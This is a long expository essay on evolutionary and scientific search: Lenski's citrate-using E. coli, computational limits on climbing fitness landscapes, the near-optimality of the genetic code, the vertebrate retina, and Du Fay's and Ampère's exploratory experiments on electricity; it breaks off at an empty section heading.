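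In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) asked whether the ability needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or whether earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve. To find out, they revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again.

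In three sets of replays with 72, 340 and 2,800 cultures, citrate users appeared 4, 5 and 8 times. Bacteria from later generations were significantly more likely to produce them. Blount and colleagues also tested 8.4 trillion ancestral cells and 9 trillion cells descended from the first 15,000 generations, and found no citrate users. They concluded that at least one enabling mutation had arisen by generation 20,000. Chance still mattered, because most replays produced no citrate users even when the bacteria had that mutation.

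Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, found that the decisive mutation was a duplication, in which the cell copied a stretch of about 2,900 DNA letters and placed the copy next to the original. This put the gene for a citrate transporter beside a switch that is active when oxygen is present. The first citrate users grew poorly on citrate, and further copies of the new arrangement improved their growth. The duplication was a single mutation, but it changed far more letters than any step on the maps of single-letter changes, so it counts as a local step only if the neighbourhood includes duplications.

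One mutation that helped make citrate use possible first spread for a reason unrelated to using citrate. Quandt and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation in the Lenski evolution experiment*, found that it made the enzyme citrate synthase more active, which helped the bacteria grow on acetate, one of their waste products. The mutation later helped the first weak citrate users survive. Once the bacteria used citrate well, it became harmful, and new mutations reduced the enzyme's activity to below its original level. The mutation was a stepping stone because it led to citrate use without resembling it.

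However, selection for the best available mutations delayed citrate use, a larger gain, by thousands of generations. Leon and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides*, put the transporter mutation into bacteria from many stages of the population's history. It gave a slight advantage even in the original ancestor, but much better mutations for growing on glucose were available at that time, and bacteria carrying them would have outcompeted a citrate user. Some of the mutations that spread also made the transporter mutation harmful. Citrate use had a good chance only after other mutations had reversed this effect and adaptation to glucose had slowed.

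Critics think the experiment made citrate use look rarer than it is. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid evolution of citrate utilization by Escherichia coli by direct selection requires citT and dctA*, kept bacteria for long periods with citrate as the main remaining food. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some within 12 generations and the rest within about 100. So the long wait depended on the daily transfers, which gave a weak citrate user only a few hours a day to benefit. The replays still show that, under those transfers, a population's evolutionary history affected its chance of evolving citrate use.

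### One peak, and still a very long climb

The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev has proposed a reason why improvement might continue almost indefinitely even if the environment never changes. In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (preprint 2018, journal publication 2019), he argues that some landscapes are so hard to climb that a population can't reach even a local peak in any realistic time. Wright had assumed that reaching the nearest peak is easy. Biologists often conclude that a trait is locally optimal because natural selection drives its evolution, but Kaznatcheev treats these as separate claims.

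The argument sorts landscapes by how their sites interact:

- On a smooth landscape there is no sign epistasis, so each site has one better state whatever the others are doing. Each uphill step settles a site for good, and a climb over n sites takes at most n steps.
- On a semismooth landscape, one mutation can turn another from helpful to harmful, but no two mutations do this to each other. There is still only one peak, and every genotype has a direct uphill path to it.
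- A rugged landscape contains pairs that do reverse each other's effects, and it can have several peaks.

A semismooth landscape sounds easy, since a short route to the top always exists. The trouble is that a climber who sees only the next step may miss it. Kaznatcheev (2020), in *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology*, gives a recipe for landscapes on which steepest ascent takes a very long way round. The recipe starts with two sites whose fitness values are 2 for 00, 3 for 01, 4 for 10 and 6 for 11. Steepest ascent goes from 00 through 10 to 11 in two steps. Adding two more sites by the recipe produces this climb:

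| Step | Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0000 | 2 |
| 1 | 1000 | 4 |
| 2 | 1100 | 6 |
| 3 | 1110 | 8 |
| 4 | 1111 | 12 |
| 5 | 0111 | 14 |
| 6 | 0011 | 16 |

The first two sites switch on, then the new pair switches on, and then the first two switch off again because the new pair has reversed which states are better there. A shorter uphill path leads from 0000 to the peak in two steps, through 0010, which has a fitness of 3. Steepest ascent doesn't take it because 1000 offers a larger gain.

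With each added pair of sites, the climber must complete the whole previous climb, take two more steps, and then do a mirror image of that climb. The number of steps grows from 2 to 6 to 14 to 30, and for 2n sites it is 2^(n+1) − 2. With 120 sites, the climb is about 2.3 × 10^18 steps, which would take about five times the age of the universe at one step per second.

One might hope to escape by starting elsewhere, taking bigger steps or choosing among them differently. Kaznatcheev deals with each:

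- From a random starting point, the climb is still exponentially long at least a quarter of the time. If a genome contains ten separate copies of such a landscape, the chance that at least one is slow is about 94%.
- If a step can change up to k sites, adding k + 1 sites at each stage instead of two restores the long climb.
- Random ascent also fails on some semismooth landscapes. Matoušek and Szabó proved in 2006 that from almost any start it can need more steps than any fixed power of n.

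Kaznatcheev therefore suggests picturing a maze instead of a mountain, an image that Telescopic Turnip's *The computational complexity of progress* carries over to technology.

### When even a local peak is hard to find

A semismooth landscape always has a short way up that someone with a map of the whole landscape could find, but a rugged landscape may not have one. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, had already shown this for Kauffman's NK model, using a class of problems called PLS ("polynomial local search").

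A problem belongs to PLS if it asks for a local peak and three tasks are quick: producing a first candidate, scoring a candidate, and either finding a better neighbour or confirming that there is none. Each step up is quick, but the number of steps may be enormous. The hardest problems in the class are called PLS-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, even finding a local peak can be hard, as finding the global optimum was already known to be.

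Kaznatcheev's proof translates a known PLS-complete puzzle into genes. In the puzzle, a player sets on/off switches to maximise the total weight of the conditions satisfied. Each condition involves two switches and is satisfied if at least one is set as it requires. In the translation, each switch becomes a gene, and each condition becomes another gene whose contribution depends on its own state and on the two switches, so K = 2. Once all the condition genes are on, every uphill path in the landscape matches one in the puzzle.

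Some NK landscapes with K = 2 provably have starting points from which every uphill path to any peak is exponentially long. If PLS-complete problems have no fast solution, then no efficient process can quickly find a local peak on every K = 2 landscape, even if it uses recombination, drift or long jumps. The ways of leaving a peak that help populations on small landscapes would not help here, because the population never reaches a peak.

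Getting close is easier, in a particular sense. Suppose a population stops when no single mutation would raise its fitness by more than a share s. Until then, each step of steepest ascent multiplies fitness by more than 1 + s, so the number of steps is at most about

(1 + 1/s) × ln R,

where R is the highest possible fitness divided by the smallest possible improvement. If R is a million, the limit is about 1,400 steps for s = 1% and 13,800 for s = 0.1%. A hard landscape can therefore use up its large gains fairly soon while small ones continue for a very long time. Kaznatcheev shows that, on the hardest landscapes, the best available gain cannot shrink exponentially but can shrink as a power law.

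Under the power law for Lenski's bacteria, the proportional gain in fitness per generation is ab/(1 + bt), which is close to a/t for large t. On the long winding climb, the best available gain also falls roughly as 1/t, though t there counts mutations instead of generations. Kaznatcheev takes the resemblance as a sign that *E. coli* may be on a hard landscape.

If improvements never run out, traits that help organisms find them could also last. Learning is one example. It uses energy and produces mistakes, so once a population reaches a fitness peak, an inborn version of the same behaviour should replace it. Biologists usually attribute the survival of learning to a changing environment, but Kaznatcheev points out that it could also survive because the population never reaches a peak.

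However, selection does not reliably favour faster searching. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) studied self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete. Over about 15,000 generations, the programs adapted best with about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When the mutation rate could itself evolve, it settled more than a hundred times lower. In head-to-head contests, programs that never mutated drove out those with the best long-term rate within 40 generations in all 50 runs, because most mutations do immediate harm and the benefits come later. On a simple landscape without valleys, the rate evolved to nearly its best value. Six of Lenski's populations did evolve much higher mutation rates, so selection for immediate benefit does not always push the rate down.

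### Which interactions make a climb slow

Several papers from 2026 explain what makes a landscape hard by drawing a network in which each site is a dot and a line joins any two sites that interact. Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026), in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*, collect the known limits for n on/off sites. The table gives worst cases over all landscapes of each type. The last column assumes a climber who always picks the shortest uphill route, so an exponential entry there means every hill climber can fail.

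| Interaction network | Longest climb | Steepest ascent | Shortest climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions | n | n | n |
| Star: one hub, no other links | grows as n² | 2(n − 1) | n |
| Tree: no loops | n(n + 1)/2 | grows as n² | n |
| Treedepth 3 | exponential | at least grows as n² | at most 3n − 1 |
| Pathwidth 2 | exponential | exponential | unknown |
| Pathwidth 3 | exponential | exponential | exponential |

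Pathwidth measures how far a network is from a simple chain. At pathwidth 3, the sites can be arranged in a sequence of overlapping groups of at most four, so that every interaction falls inside a group and each site appears only in consecutive groups. Earlier networks on which every climb is exponentially long had pathwidth 4 or more. Kaznatcheev and Volgering reduced this to 3 by adding two "control" sites to each block of six to close off the shortcuts. They conjecture that no such network exists at pathwidth 2.

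Treedepth 3 means that the sites fit into family trees of three levels, with every interaction between an ancestor and a descendant. In Cohen and colleagues' example, many triangles share one central site, like the blades of a windmill. Fixing the central site in either state leaves separate pairs, which are easy to climb. If the central site can vary, an uphill path across 101 sites can take more than 335 million steps, while another uphill path from the same start takes at most 302. The speed of evolution on such a landscape depends on which path it follows.

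Some networks guarantee a reasonably quick climb. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* considers landscapes with n sites in which every interaction involves at least one of k hub sites. On these landscapes, steepest ascent takes at most 2^(2k) × (n − k + 1) steps, and random ascent takes at most 2^k × n(n − k) on average. With 1,000 sites and three hubs, the limits are about 64,000 and 8 million steps. The limits grow quickly with the number of hubs. This growth is partly unavoidable, because on some landscapes with 20 hubs every climber must take at least 72 million steps.

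The order in which sites depend on one another also matters. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez found random ascent more reliable than steepest ascent on single-peaked landscapes whose sites can be ranked so that each has a clear best state once the earlier ones are in theirs. Random ascent settles the sites in that order, whereas steepest ascent may keep making large gains at later sites while an early one is still wrong.

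### Is the landscape hard, or only large?

Lenski's bacteria would still be improving today even on a smooth landscape. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million letters, and populations with normal mutation rates gained on the order of a hundred mutations in their first 50,000 generations, or about one every 500. If a thousand simple, independent improvements were available, a population would take 500,000 generations, or about 200 years, to acquire them all at that pace. The power law doesn't settle whether the landscape is smooth either, because Wiser and colleagues derived one without a maze-like landscape, from a model in which beneficial mutations compete and each new one helps less than the last.

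Repeated reversals would be better evidence, because a climb with more steps than there are sites has to change some site more than once, while a smooth climb never does. The rise and later fall of citrate synthase activity is a small example, although it involved different mutations and followed a change of diet. A hundred mutations among millions of letters are too few to show whether reversals are common.

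Kaznatcheev's candidates among single genes are also tentative. Researchers measured 981 single-letter mutants of a yeast gene for a small nucleolar RNA and found none fitter than the natural version. Among 207 mutants of a transfer RNA gene, two were clearly fitter, so that gene is not at a peak. It also showed more than 160 cases of sign epistasis, while the first gene showed none. We would expect this pattern if the transfer RNA gene had the harder landscape. But a gene slightly off its peak in the laboratory may be at its peak in the wild.

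The proofs concern worst cases, and Kaznatcheev does not claim that hard landscapes are common. He expects them to be scarce among randomly generated NK landscapes, which fits the short walks that Kauffman and Levin calculated. But he argues that nobody has shown that natural landscapes are random in this way, and that hard cases might be common if simple rules generate landscapes. A separate theory gives some support. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues found that adaptation can take time exponential in sequence length even where selection points towards the target over a broad region.

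The hard examples also need an extreme range of fitness effects. In the windmill, the weights grow 11-fold with each added group of four sites, so after seven groups the largest is about 19 million times the smallest. Kaznatcheev notes that chance overrides selection when an advantage is smaller than about one divided by the population size. In a population of 5 million, the smallest steps near the top of that climb would be too small for selection to act on, so the population would drift among nearly equal genotypes instead of following the path. This makes these exact constructions implausible as models of bacteria, though less extreme landscapes could still be slow to climb.

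Fitness landscapes also rarely stay fixed. Kaznatcheev acknowledged in 2013 that a fixed landscape is realistic only over fairly short periods, because organisms change their surroundings. This happens even in Lenski's flasks. Good and colleagues found that separate lineages coexisted for thousands of generations in most of the populations, which suggests they lived in different ways, and the citrate users altered the food supply for the bacteria around them. Some of the continuing improvement may therefore be adaptation to other bacteria rather than a long climb on one fixed landscape.

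Kaznatcheev replies that a fixed landscape is a special case of a changing one, so changing landscapes as a class cannot be easier to climb than fixed ones. That is true of the worst case, but a particular change can still help a population by opening a shorter path uphill. Populations in a changing world would also keep adapting whether or not any single landscape was hard to climb.

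## How good is the genetic code?

Lenski can revive the ancestors of his bacteria, but biologists can see only the end result of most evolution. The genetic code, the set of rules by which cells translate genes into proteins, is a good test of how much biologists can learn from the result alone. Nearly all living things use the same code, and a computer can compare it with millions of alternatives. On the usual measure, the code is far better than almost any random code but clearly worse than the best codes that researchers have found.

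### What makes a code good

A cell builds a protein by reading a copy of a gene three letters at a time. Each group of three letters is a codon. There are four possible letters (U, C, A and G), so there are 4^3 = 64 codons. Three of them mean "stop" and the other 61 stand for 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one codon.

Errors happen when a mutation changes a letter or when the cell misreads one. If the wrong codon stands for the same amino acid, the protein doesn't change. If it stands for a chemically similar one, the protein will often still work. A good code therefore assigns the same or similar amino acids to codons that cells easily confuse.

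Most researchers measure the similarity of amino acids by polar requirement, a number that reflects how strongly an amino acid interacts with water. It ranges from 4.8 for cysteine to 13.0 for aspartic acid. Researchers usually score an error by squaring the difference between the two amino acids' values. The table shows every single-letter error in UUU, which stands for phenylalanine (5.0). The weights, taken from *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (Freeland and Hurst, 1998), are rough estimates of how often cells make each kind of misreading.

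| UUU misread as | Amino acid | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUU | leucine | 0.01 | 1 |
| AUU | isoleucine | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| GUU | valine | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| UCU | serine | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| UAU | tyrosine | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| UGU | cysteine | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| UUC | phenylalanine | 0 | 1 |
| UUA | leucine | 0.01 | 1 |
| UUG | leucine | 0.01 | 1 |

The weighted average penalty is about 0.6. If UCU stood for aspartic acid instead of serine, the penalty for that error would be 64 and the average would rise to about 5.7. The penalty for a whole code is an average of this kind over all its codons.

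### Better than almost every random code

Freeland and Hurst made a million alternative codes by shuffling the 20 amino acids among the natural code's groups of codons, leaving the stop codons in place. When all errors had equal weight, 114 of the million codes had a lower error score than the natural one. With the weights in the table, only one did. It scored 2.61, compared with 2.63 for the natural code and 7.63 for the average random code. Freeland and Hurst concluded that natural selection had probably shaped the code to limit the damage from errors.

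Even if only one in a million codes is better than the natural one, the natural code could still be far from the best. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, ways to shuffle 20 amino acids, so about 2.4 trillion of these codes would be better. We can't learn much from a random sample about how good the best of them are.

To find out, one has to search for good codes. Santos and Monteagudo (2017), in *Inclusion of the fitness sharing technique in an evolutionary algorithm*, did this with a simulated population of codes that repeatedly swapped amino acids and kept the better results. With equal weights, the natural code costs 5.19 and the average random code about 9.41. The search found a code that costs 3.50, in about 50 generations. The natural code has therefore covered

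(9.41 − 5.19) / (9.41 − 3.50) = 71%

of the distance from the random average to the best code found. It is the same code, with the same weights, that beat all but 114 of a million random ones. Very good codes are so rare that random sampling almost never finds one, but a search that builds on its earlier successes finds them easily.

### Half way up a hill

In *Evolution of the genetic code*, Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin (2007) asked where the natural code sits on its fitness landscape. Each step in their model swaps the meanings of two blocks of codons. The search uses steepest ascent, so it always makes the swap that increases fitness most.

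The natural code reached a local peak after 9 swaps, while 300 random codes needed 19 on average. A typical random code took about 8 swaps to become as good as the natural one and another 11 to reach its own peak. The natural code is therefore about half way up in swaps, but much closer to the top in cost, because the early swaps bring most of the gain. Its cost is 91% of the way from that of the average random code to that of the peak it reached, or 80% with another measure of how much amino acids differ.

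The peak is average, since half of the random codes ended on a better one. 81% of them ended with a better score than the natural code has now. So evolution did not find the global optimum on this measure, and reaching a code as good as ours does not require a global search.

Real evolution probably did not proceed by such swaps. The biologist David Ardell, who reviewed the paper, objected that a swap would disrupt the genes that already depended on the code, and Novozhilov and colleagues agreed that their model was deliberately unrealistic. Their result shows how good the code is compared with its alternatives, but does not explain how it evolved.

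### Other comparisons, other verdicts

Shuffling keeps the natural code's groups of codons intact, and those groups are a large part of what makes it robust. In *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code*, Omachi, Saito and Furusawa (2023) let almost any codon stand for any amino acid, which allows about 10^79 codes. They used a sampling method that seeks out rare, highly robust codes, and estimated that only one code in 10^20 is better than the natural one. This makes the natural code look far more exceptional than it did under shuffling, though about 10^59 codes are still better.

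The good codes fell into four separate groups. In 100,000 simulated evolutionary runs, up to 30% of the successful ones reached a group that contained only 3% of the good codes. The hill leading to that group has a wide base, so many populations started climbing it early and could not cross to another later. As with the measured landscapes of single genes, the size of a peak's basin mattered more than what was at the top. Santos and Monteagudo used a different search method and found no deep and separate peaks, so the large-scale shape of this landscape is still uncertain.

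The genetic code looks much less remarkable when it is judged on more than one chemical property. Rozhoňová, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability*, measured robustness as the share of mutations that leave several properties of the amino acid unchanged. The natural code scored 38.5%, and 5.48% of 100,000 shuffled codes scored at least as high.

The genetic code also affects how proteins evolve, since it determines which amino acids are one mutation apart. With the natural code, the landscape of the antibody-binding protein GB1 has 115 peaks. With the typical shuffled code it has 231, and only 0.037% of shuffled codes give 115 or fewer. For the enzyme DHFR, however, about a fifth of the shuffled codes did as well as the natural one. The natural code seems to make some proteins unusually easy to improve, but not proteins in general.

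Even whether the natural code is on a local peak depends on how errors are weighted and scored. Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, examined the 1,159 codes that differ from the natural one in the meaning of a single codon. They varied the weight given to the most common kind of error at the third letter, in which U and C, or A and G, replace each other. If errors are scored by the plain difference in polar requirement, the natural code scores better than all of these codes once the weight exceeds about 4.2. If they are scored by the squared difference, the weight has to exceed about 214. The realistic range is roughly 5 to 8, estimated from data on mutations because data on misreading are scarce.

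Seo and colleagues take this as support for using the plain difference. Their reasoning is partly circular, because they prefer a measure for making the code look optimal. Ardell had made the same objection in 2007 to choosing cost measures by how well the code scores on them.

A code that only minimised errors would give almost every codon to one amino acid, and cells could not build useful proteins with it. Seo and colleagues therefore added a second goal, that the number of codons for each amino acid should match how much of it organisms use. The natural code is near the best available compromise between the two goals. How good the code is depends on the goals used to judge it, and nobody knows exactly what evolution was optimising.

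### The frozen accident and its rivals

Francis Crick suggested in 1968 that the genetic code stopped changing once organisms relied on many finely tuned proteins, because a new meaning for one codon would have altered every protein that used it. Koonin (2017), in *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, quotes him as saying that "any change would be lethal, or at least very strongly selected against". This is a biological case of lock-in, in which an early choice persists because it has become hard to reverse.

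There is good evidence that the code froze. The known variants differ from the standard code in only one or two codons, mostly ones that mean "stop" or stand for rare amino acids. They occur mainly in organisms and organelles with small genomes, where a change harms fewer proteins. Engineered bacteria can survive with altered codes. Koonin thinks this suggests that other codes may be nearly as good as the standard one, and that evolution doesn't reach them because a valley of lower fitness lies in between.

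Gene sharing may also have kept the code uniform, because an organism with a different code cannot properly use its neighbours' genes. In simulations that Kalin Vetsigian, Carl Woese and Nigel Goldenfeld published in 2006, many codes arose when organisms did not exchange genes, but only a few survived when they did.

The "accident" half of Crick's idea is weaker, because the code is clearly not random. One rival theory is that amino acids are chemically attracted to their own codons. Experiments have found convincing evidence of this for only five amino acids, all complex ones that probably weren't available when the code began. Another theory is that the code grew along with metabolism, and each new amino acid took over codons from the amino acid that cells made it from. In *The series of genetic codes that preceded our own*, Masel, Douglas and colleagues inferred from ancient protein sequences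 the order in which amino acids joined the code. This order fits the metabolic theory for six pairs of amino acids and contradicts it for four.

A third theory is selection for robustness, as Freeland and Hurst proposed. But robustness could also have arisen as a by-product. If new amino acids tended to take codons from similar ones, errors would have become less harmful even if selection never favoured codes for their robustness. A reviewer of Novozhilov and Koonin's *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes* compared this to the red colour of blood, a side-effect of its ability to carry oxygen. The possibility of a by-product is a serious problem for the argument from random codes. As Masel and colleagues point out, the code was probably built up step by step and never competed with a million random shuffles. Its advantage over them needs an explanation, but that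 explanation need not be selection for robustness.

These theories are compatible, and several of the processes may have acted at different times. Freezing also explains how the code could stop changing before it reached a local optimum. The landscapes in these studies include only the harm done by errors, whereas Crick's valleys come from the harm that a new code does to existing proteins. A code can therefore have many neighbours that score better in the model but that evolution could not reach.

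### Should biologists assume optimality?

The American biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised a more general objection in 1979. They criticised colleagues for treating each trait of an organism as the best solution to some problem, and for looking for another story about a trait's purpose when one failed. They compared some traits to spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces that appear when a builder sets a dome on arches. The spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice hold fine mosaics, but they exist because of the arches. Traits can likewise be by-products, or result from chance or from the way embryos grow.

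The British biologist John Maynard Smith had defended optimality models a year earlier. To build one, a biologist specifies an organism's options, its constraints and what it gains from each option, then predicts which option is best. If the prediction is wrong, at least one of these assumptions is false. In Maynard Smith's view, the model tests these assumptions, not the general idea that nature optimises.

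In a well-known study from the 1970s, Geoffrey Parker examined how long male dung flies mate. A male that mates for longer fertilises more eggs but has less time to find other females. Parker measured both effects and calculated that the best mating time was about 41 minutes. Real males mated for about 36 minutes. The model was roughly right, and the difference gave biologists a reason to look for factors the model had left out.

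Research on the code gives some support to both sides. The codons for arginine are one letter away from those of several very different amino acids, which makes some of the most harmful errors possible. Biologists who noticed this suggested that arginine was a late addition, and Masel and colleagues also place it late, based on separate evidence from ancient proteins. Comparing the code with an ideal therefore led to a claim about history that other data could check, as Maynard Smith would have wanted. On the other hand, Omachi and colleagues mention the possibility that the code is the global optimum of some fitness measure that nobody has identified. That may be true, but without independent evidence for the measure, no result could refute it, which is the kind of reasoning Gould and Lewontin objected to.

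### Is the eye badly designed?

In the eyes of humans and other vertebrates, light passes through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the photoreceptors, the cells that detect it. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's photoreceptors face the light, and its eye has no blind spot. Many biologists have therefore cited the vertebrate retina as bad design. Telescopic Turnip calls it "inside-out", though a reader replied that the layout may be superior.

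The layout does have advantages. Photoreceptors use a lot of energy, and in vertebrates they sit next to a rich blood supply and a layer of cells that recycles their light-sensitive molecules. The nerve layers are also less of an obstacle than they seem. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues found that long cells in the guinea pig retina, called Müller cells, guide light through these layers much as optical fibres do. The nerve layers are pushed aside in the centre of the human retina, where vision is sharpest.

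The same reader cited the detection of single photons as evidence that eyes work at the limits of physics. This is right for the photoreceptors. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people could see a flash when only about 5 to 14 photoreceptors had each absorbed one photon, and no detector can respond to less than one. But those flashes delivered between 54 and 148 photons to the front of the eye, so about nine in ten were lost on the way or passed through undetected. The eye as a whole therefore falls well short of the limit its photoreceptors reach. The photoreceptors' sensitivity also doesn't show whether they face the right way.

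None of this shows that the vertebrate layout is the best possible, since the blind spot is a real drawback. The photoreceptors face away from the light because the retina grows out of the embryo's brain as a pouch that folds in on itself. Turning them round would require reorganising an early stage of development, and biologists know of no series of small improvements that would do it. Evolution seems to have kept the layout and improved what surrounds it.

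### What the result says about the search

We can learn more about how evolution searches from the retina's layout than from its performance. Vertebrates that live in deep water, hunt by day or fly at night all have the same layout, which makes sense if each inherited it and changed it slightly. A search that started afresh for each way of life would probably have produced more variety. Arginine's place in the genetic code may be a similar trace of history. Such traces are better evidence of local search than imperfection alone, because the result of a global search can also be imperfect if the search stops early, or seem imperfect if biologists have misidentified what was being optimised.

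The genetic code's high quality is equally hard to interpret, since most of the hill-climbing searches that started from random codes ended with a better code than ours. The intermediate codes would show how our code evolved, but they disappeared billions of years ago.

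## How experimenters explored electricity

Scientists often record their intermediate ideas in notebooks, drafts and letters, whereas the intermediate versions of the genetic code have disappeared. The historian Friedrich Steinle reconstructed two episodes from the history of electricity that show how people search without a good theory to guide them. In the 1730s the French chemist Charles Du Fay found that there are two kinds of electricity. In 1820 the mathematician André-Marie Ampère worked out how electric currents act on magnets and on each other. Both men mostly made small changes and kept what they learned, as a local search does, but each also needed a concept that nobody had when he began.

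### Du Fay's two electricities

In the early eighteenth century, "electricity" meant the power of some materials, when rubbed, to attract small, light objects. Experimenters usually produced it with a glass tube about a metre long. A few had also seen repulsion, but others thought this was an illusion caused by attraction towards something else nearby.

Since 1600, experimenters had been listing which materials became electric when rubbed and which did not. Du Fay, who ran the royal botanical garden in Paris, tested every material he could find in its collections. He used the same basic test but made the materials much warmer and drier than others had. He moved one material after another to the list of those that became electric, and the crossings-out are still visible in his papers. In 1733 he concluded that everything that can be rubbed becomes electric, except metals. He also found that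 any body, except perhaps a flame, can receive electricity from another.

Repulsion was harder to understand. Du Fay varied the bodies' size and material, how they were electrified and how strongly, what they rested on, how far apart they were and what else was nearby. He found that an electric body attracts a body that is not electric, passes some electricity to it, and then repels it. But this rule covered only pairs in which one body had electrified the other.

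Du Fay's breakthrough came when he kept a scrap of gold leaf floating above an electrified glass tube and brought a third electrified body near it. Glass repelled the leaf, but copal, a hard resin, attracted it. Du Fay wrote that this "disconcerted" him "prodigiously". He tried many other materials, which fell into two groups, and proposed that there were two electricities, one typical of glass and one of resins. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract.

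| Electric bodies | Old description | Result | New description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass and glass | both electric | repel | same kind |
| Copal and copal | both electric | repel | same kind |
| Glass and copal | both electric | attract | different kinds |

No general rule in the old terms could have worked, because "both electric" applied both to pairs that attracted and to pairs that repelled. The new concept also explained the earlier rule, because a body that receives electricity from another receives the same kind, so the two repel.

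The concept of two electricities outlasted the theories about what electricity was. By 1739 a leading textbook presented them as a fact of experience. In the 1750s Benjamin Franklin explained them as a surplus and a shortage of a single fluid, and renamed them positive and negative. Du Fay had wrongly thought that a body's material alone decided which kind it acquired. In 1754 the English experimenter John Canton showed that roughened glass could acquire either kind, depending on what rubbed it.

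### Ampère's first three weeks

In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a compass needle turns when near a wire that joins the two ends of a battery. Steinle (2016), in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, recounts that researchers across Europe easily repeated the experiment but struggled to describe it. The needle turned sideways, which did not look like attraction or repulsion. Some researchers needed half a page to describe the positions of a battery, a wire and a needle, and the description applied only to that arrangement.

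Ampère learned of the discovery at a meeting of the French Academy of Sciences on 11 September and began experimenting at once. According to the Linda Hall Library, he noticed that the Earth's magnetism was also affecting the needle and found a way to cancel it. The needle then settled at right angles to the wire wherever he held it.

Ampère described his next experiments in his *Memoir Presented to the Royal Academy of Sciences* of 2 October 1820. He laid the battery or the wire horizontally, roughly in line with the compass needle's usual direction, and then changed one thing at a time:

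- When he broke the circuit, the needle returned to its usual position. The electrical "tension" between the ends of the battery was then at its highest, so tension could not be what turned the needle.
- When he added acid to water that formed part of the circuit, the needle turned further. The acid made the water a better conductor, which could only lower the tension.
- When he put one needle on the battery and another above the wire, they turned in opposite directions. When he moved the second needle below the wire, both turned the same way.

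Ampère could replace all the half-page descriptions of these results with one sentence by using the idea of an electric current that has a direction and flows round the whole circuit, including the battery. If a person lies along the current, facing the needle, with the current running from feet to head, the north-pointing end of the needle always moves to that person's left. The rule holds for both needles because the current flows one way through the wire and the opposite way through the battery.

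Ampère then set up two parallel wires, one fixed and one free to swing, and changed only the direction of the currents. The wires attracted each other when the currents ran in the same direction and repelled when they ran in opposite directions. He pointed out that this was unlike static electricity, in which like charges repel. He had expected to need a separate battery for each wire, but found that one circuit through both was enough.

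Theory partly guided these experiments. Ampère soon suspected that magnets contain circulating currents, and this idea led him to look for forces between wires. But Steinle found from previously unknown manuscripts that Ampère had no clear research programme until the end of these three weeks. In *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, the historian James Hofmann (2026) counts the exploratory experiments as one of several causes of Ampère's success, along with Ampère's philosophical views, his position outside the dominant school of French physics and lucky timing. Ampère could hardly have responded so well in 1814, when he had a crisis in his private life and was writing mathematics papers to win a seat in the Academy.

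Ampère's later work was more like a test of a theory. He assumed that every short piece of current acts on every other along the line between them, and eventually arrived at this formula for the force:

F = (i ds × i′ ds′ / r²) × (sin α sin β cos γ − ½ cos α cos β)

Here i and i′ are the strengths of the two currents, ds and ds′ are the lengths of the pieces, and r is the distance between them. The angles between each piece and the line joining them are α and β, and γ is the angle between the two planes that each contain this line and one of the pieces. A positive result means attraction. For parallel pieces side by side, α and β are 90° and γ is 0°, so the second bracket equals 1. Reversing one current makes γ 180° and the bracket −1, which gives the repulsion he had seen.

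In his 1826 book, Ampère derived the formula from four experiments in which the forces balanced and nothing moved. James Clerk Maxwell, who later developed the modern theory of electromagnetism, doubted that Ampère had discovered it that way and suspected that he had "removed all traces of the scaffolding by which he had raised it". If scientists often do this, published papers make discoveries look more like leaps than they were.

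### Experiments with no theory to test

*Entering New Fields* (Steinle, 1997) calls this way of working exploratory experimentation, which means systematically varying conditions to find regularities, without a developed theory to test. Researchers typically work this way when they lack a theory or even suitable concepts. *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology* (Elliott, 2007) identifies four features in Steinle's account. Experimenters vary many conditions, look for "if–then" rules, revise their concepts when no rule fits, and finally look for a simple set-up that contains only what the effect needs. Ampère's parallel wires are one example of such a set-up.

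The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking wrote in his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening* that "experimentation has a life of its own". Many philosophers of science had assumed that experiments were important only as tests of theories. Hacking accepted that experimenters need some ideas about nature and their apparatus, but denied that they always need a theory to test. One of his examples was David Brewster, who established many of the laws of polarised light in the 1810s. Brewster believed that light consisted of particles, yet his results later helped the rival wave theory.

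Exploratory experimentation is still common. Elliott describes a 2005 plan for finding out which tiny manufactured particles are poisonous. Researchers did not know which properties mattered, so the plan listed 15, including size, shape, surface charge and how the material had been stored. Toxicologists usually measure a dose by its mass, but they found that a smaller mass of these particles could do at least as much harm if its total surface area was larger. To make progress, they needed, as Du Fay had, a better way to describe what they were varying.

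### Is this local search?

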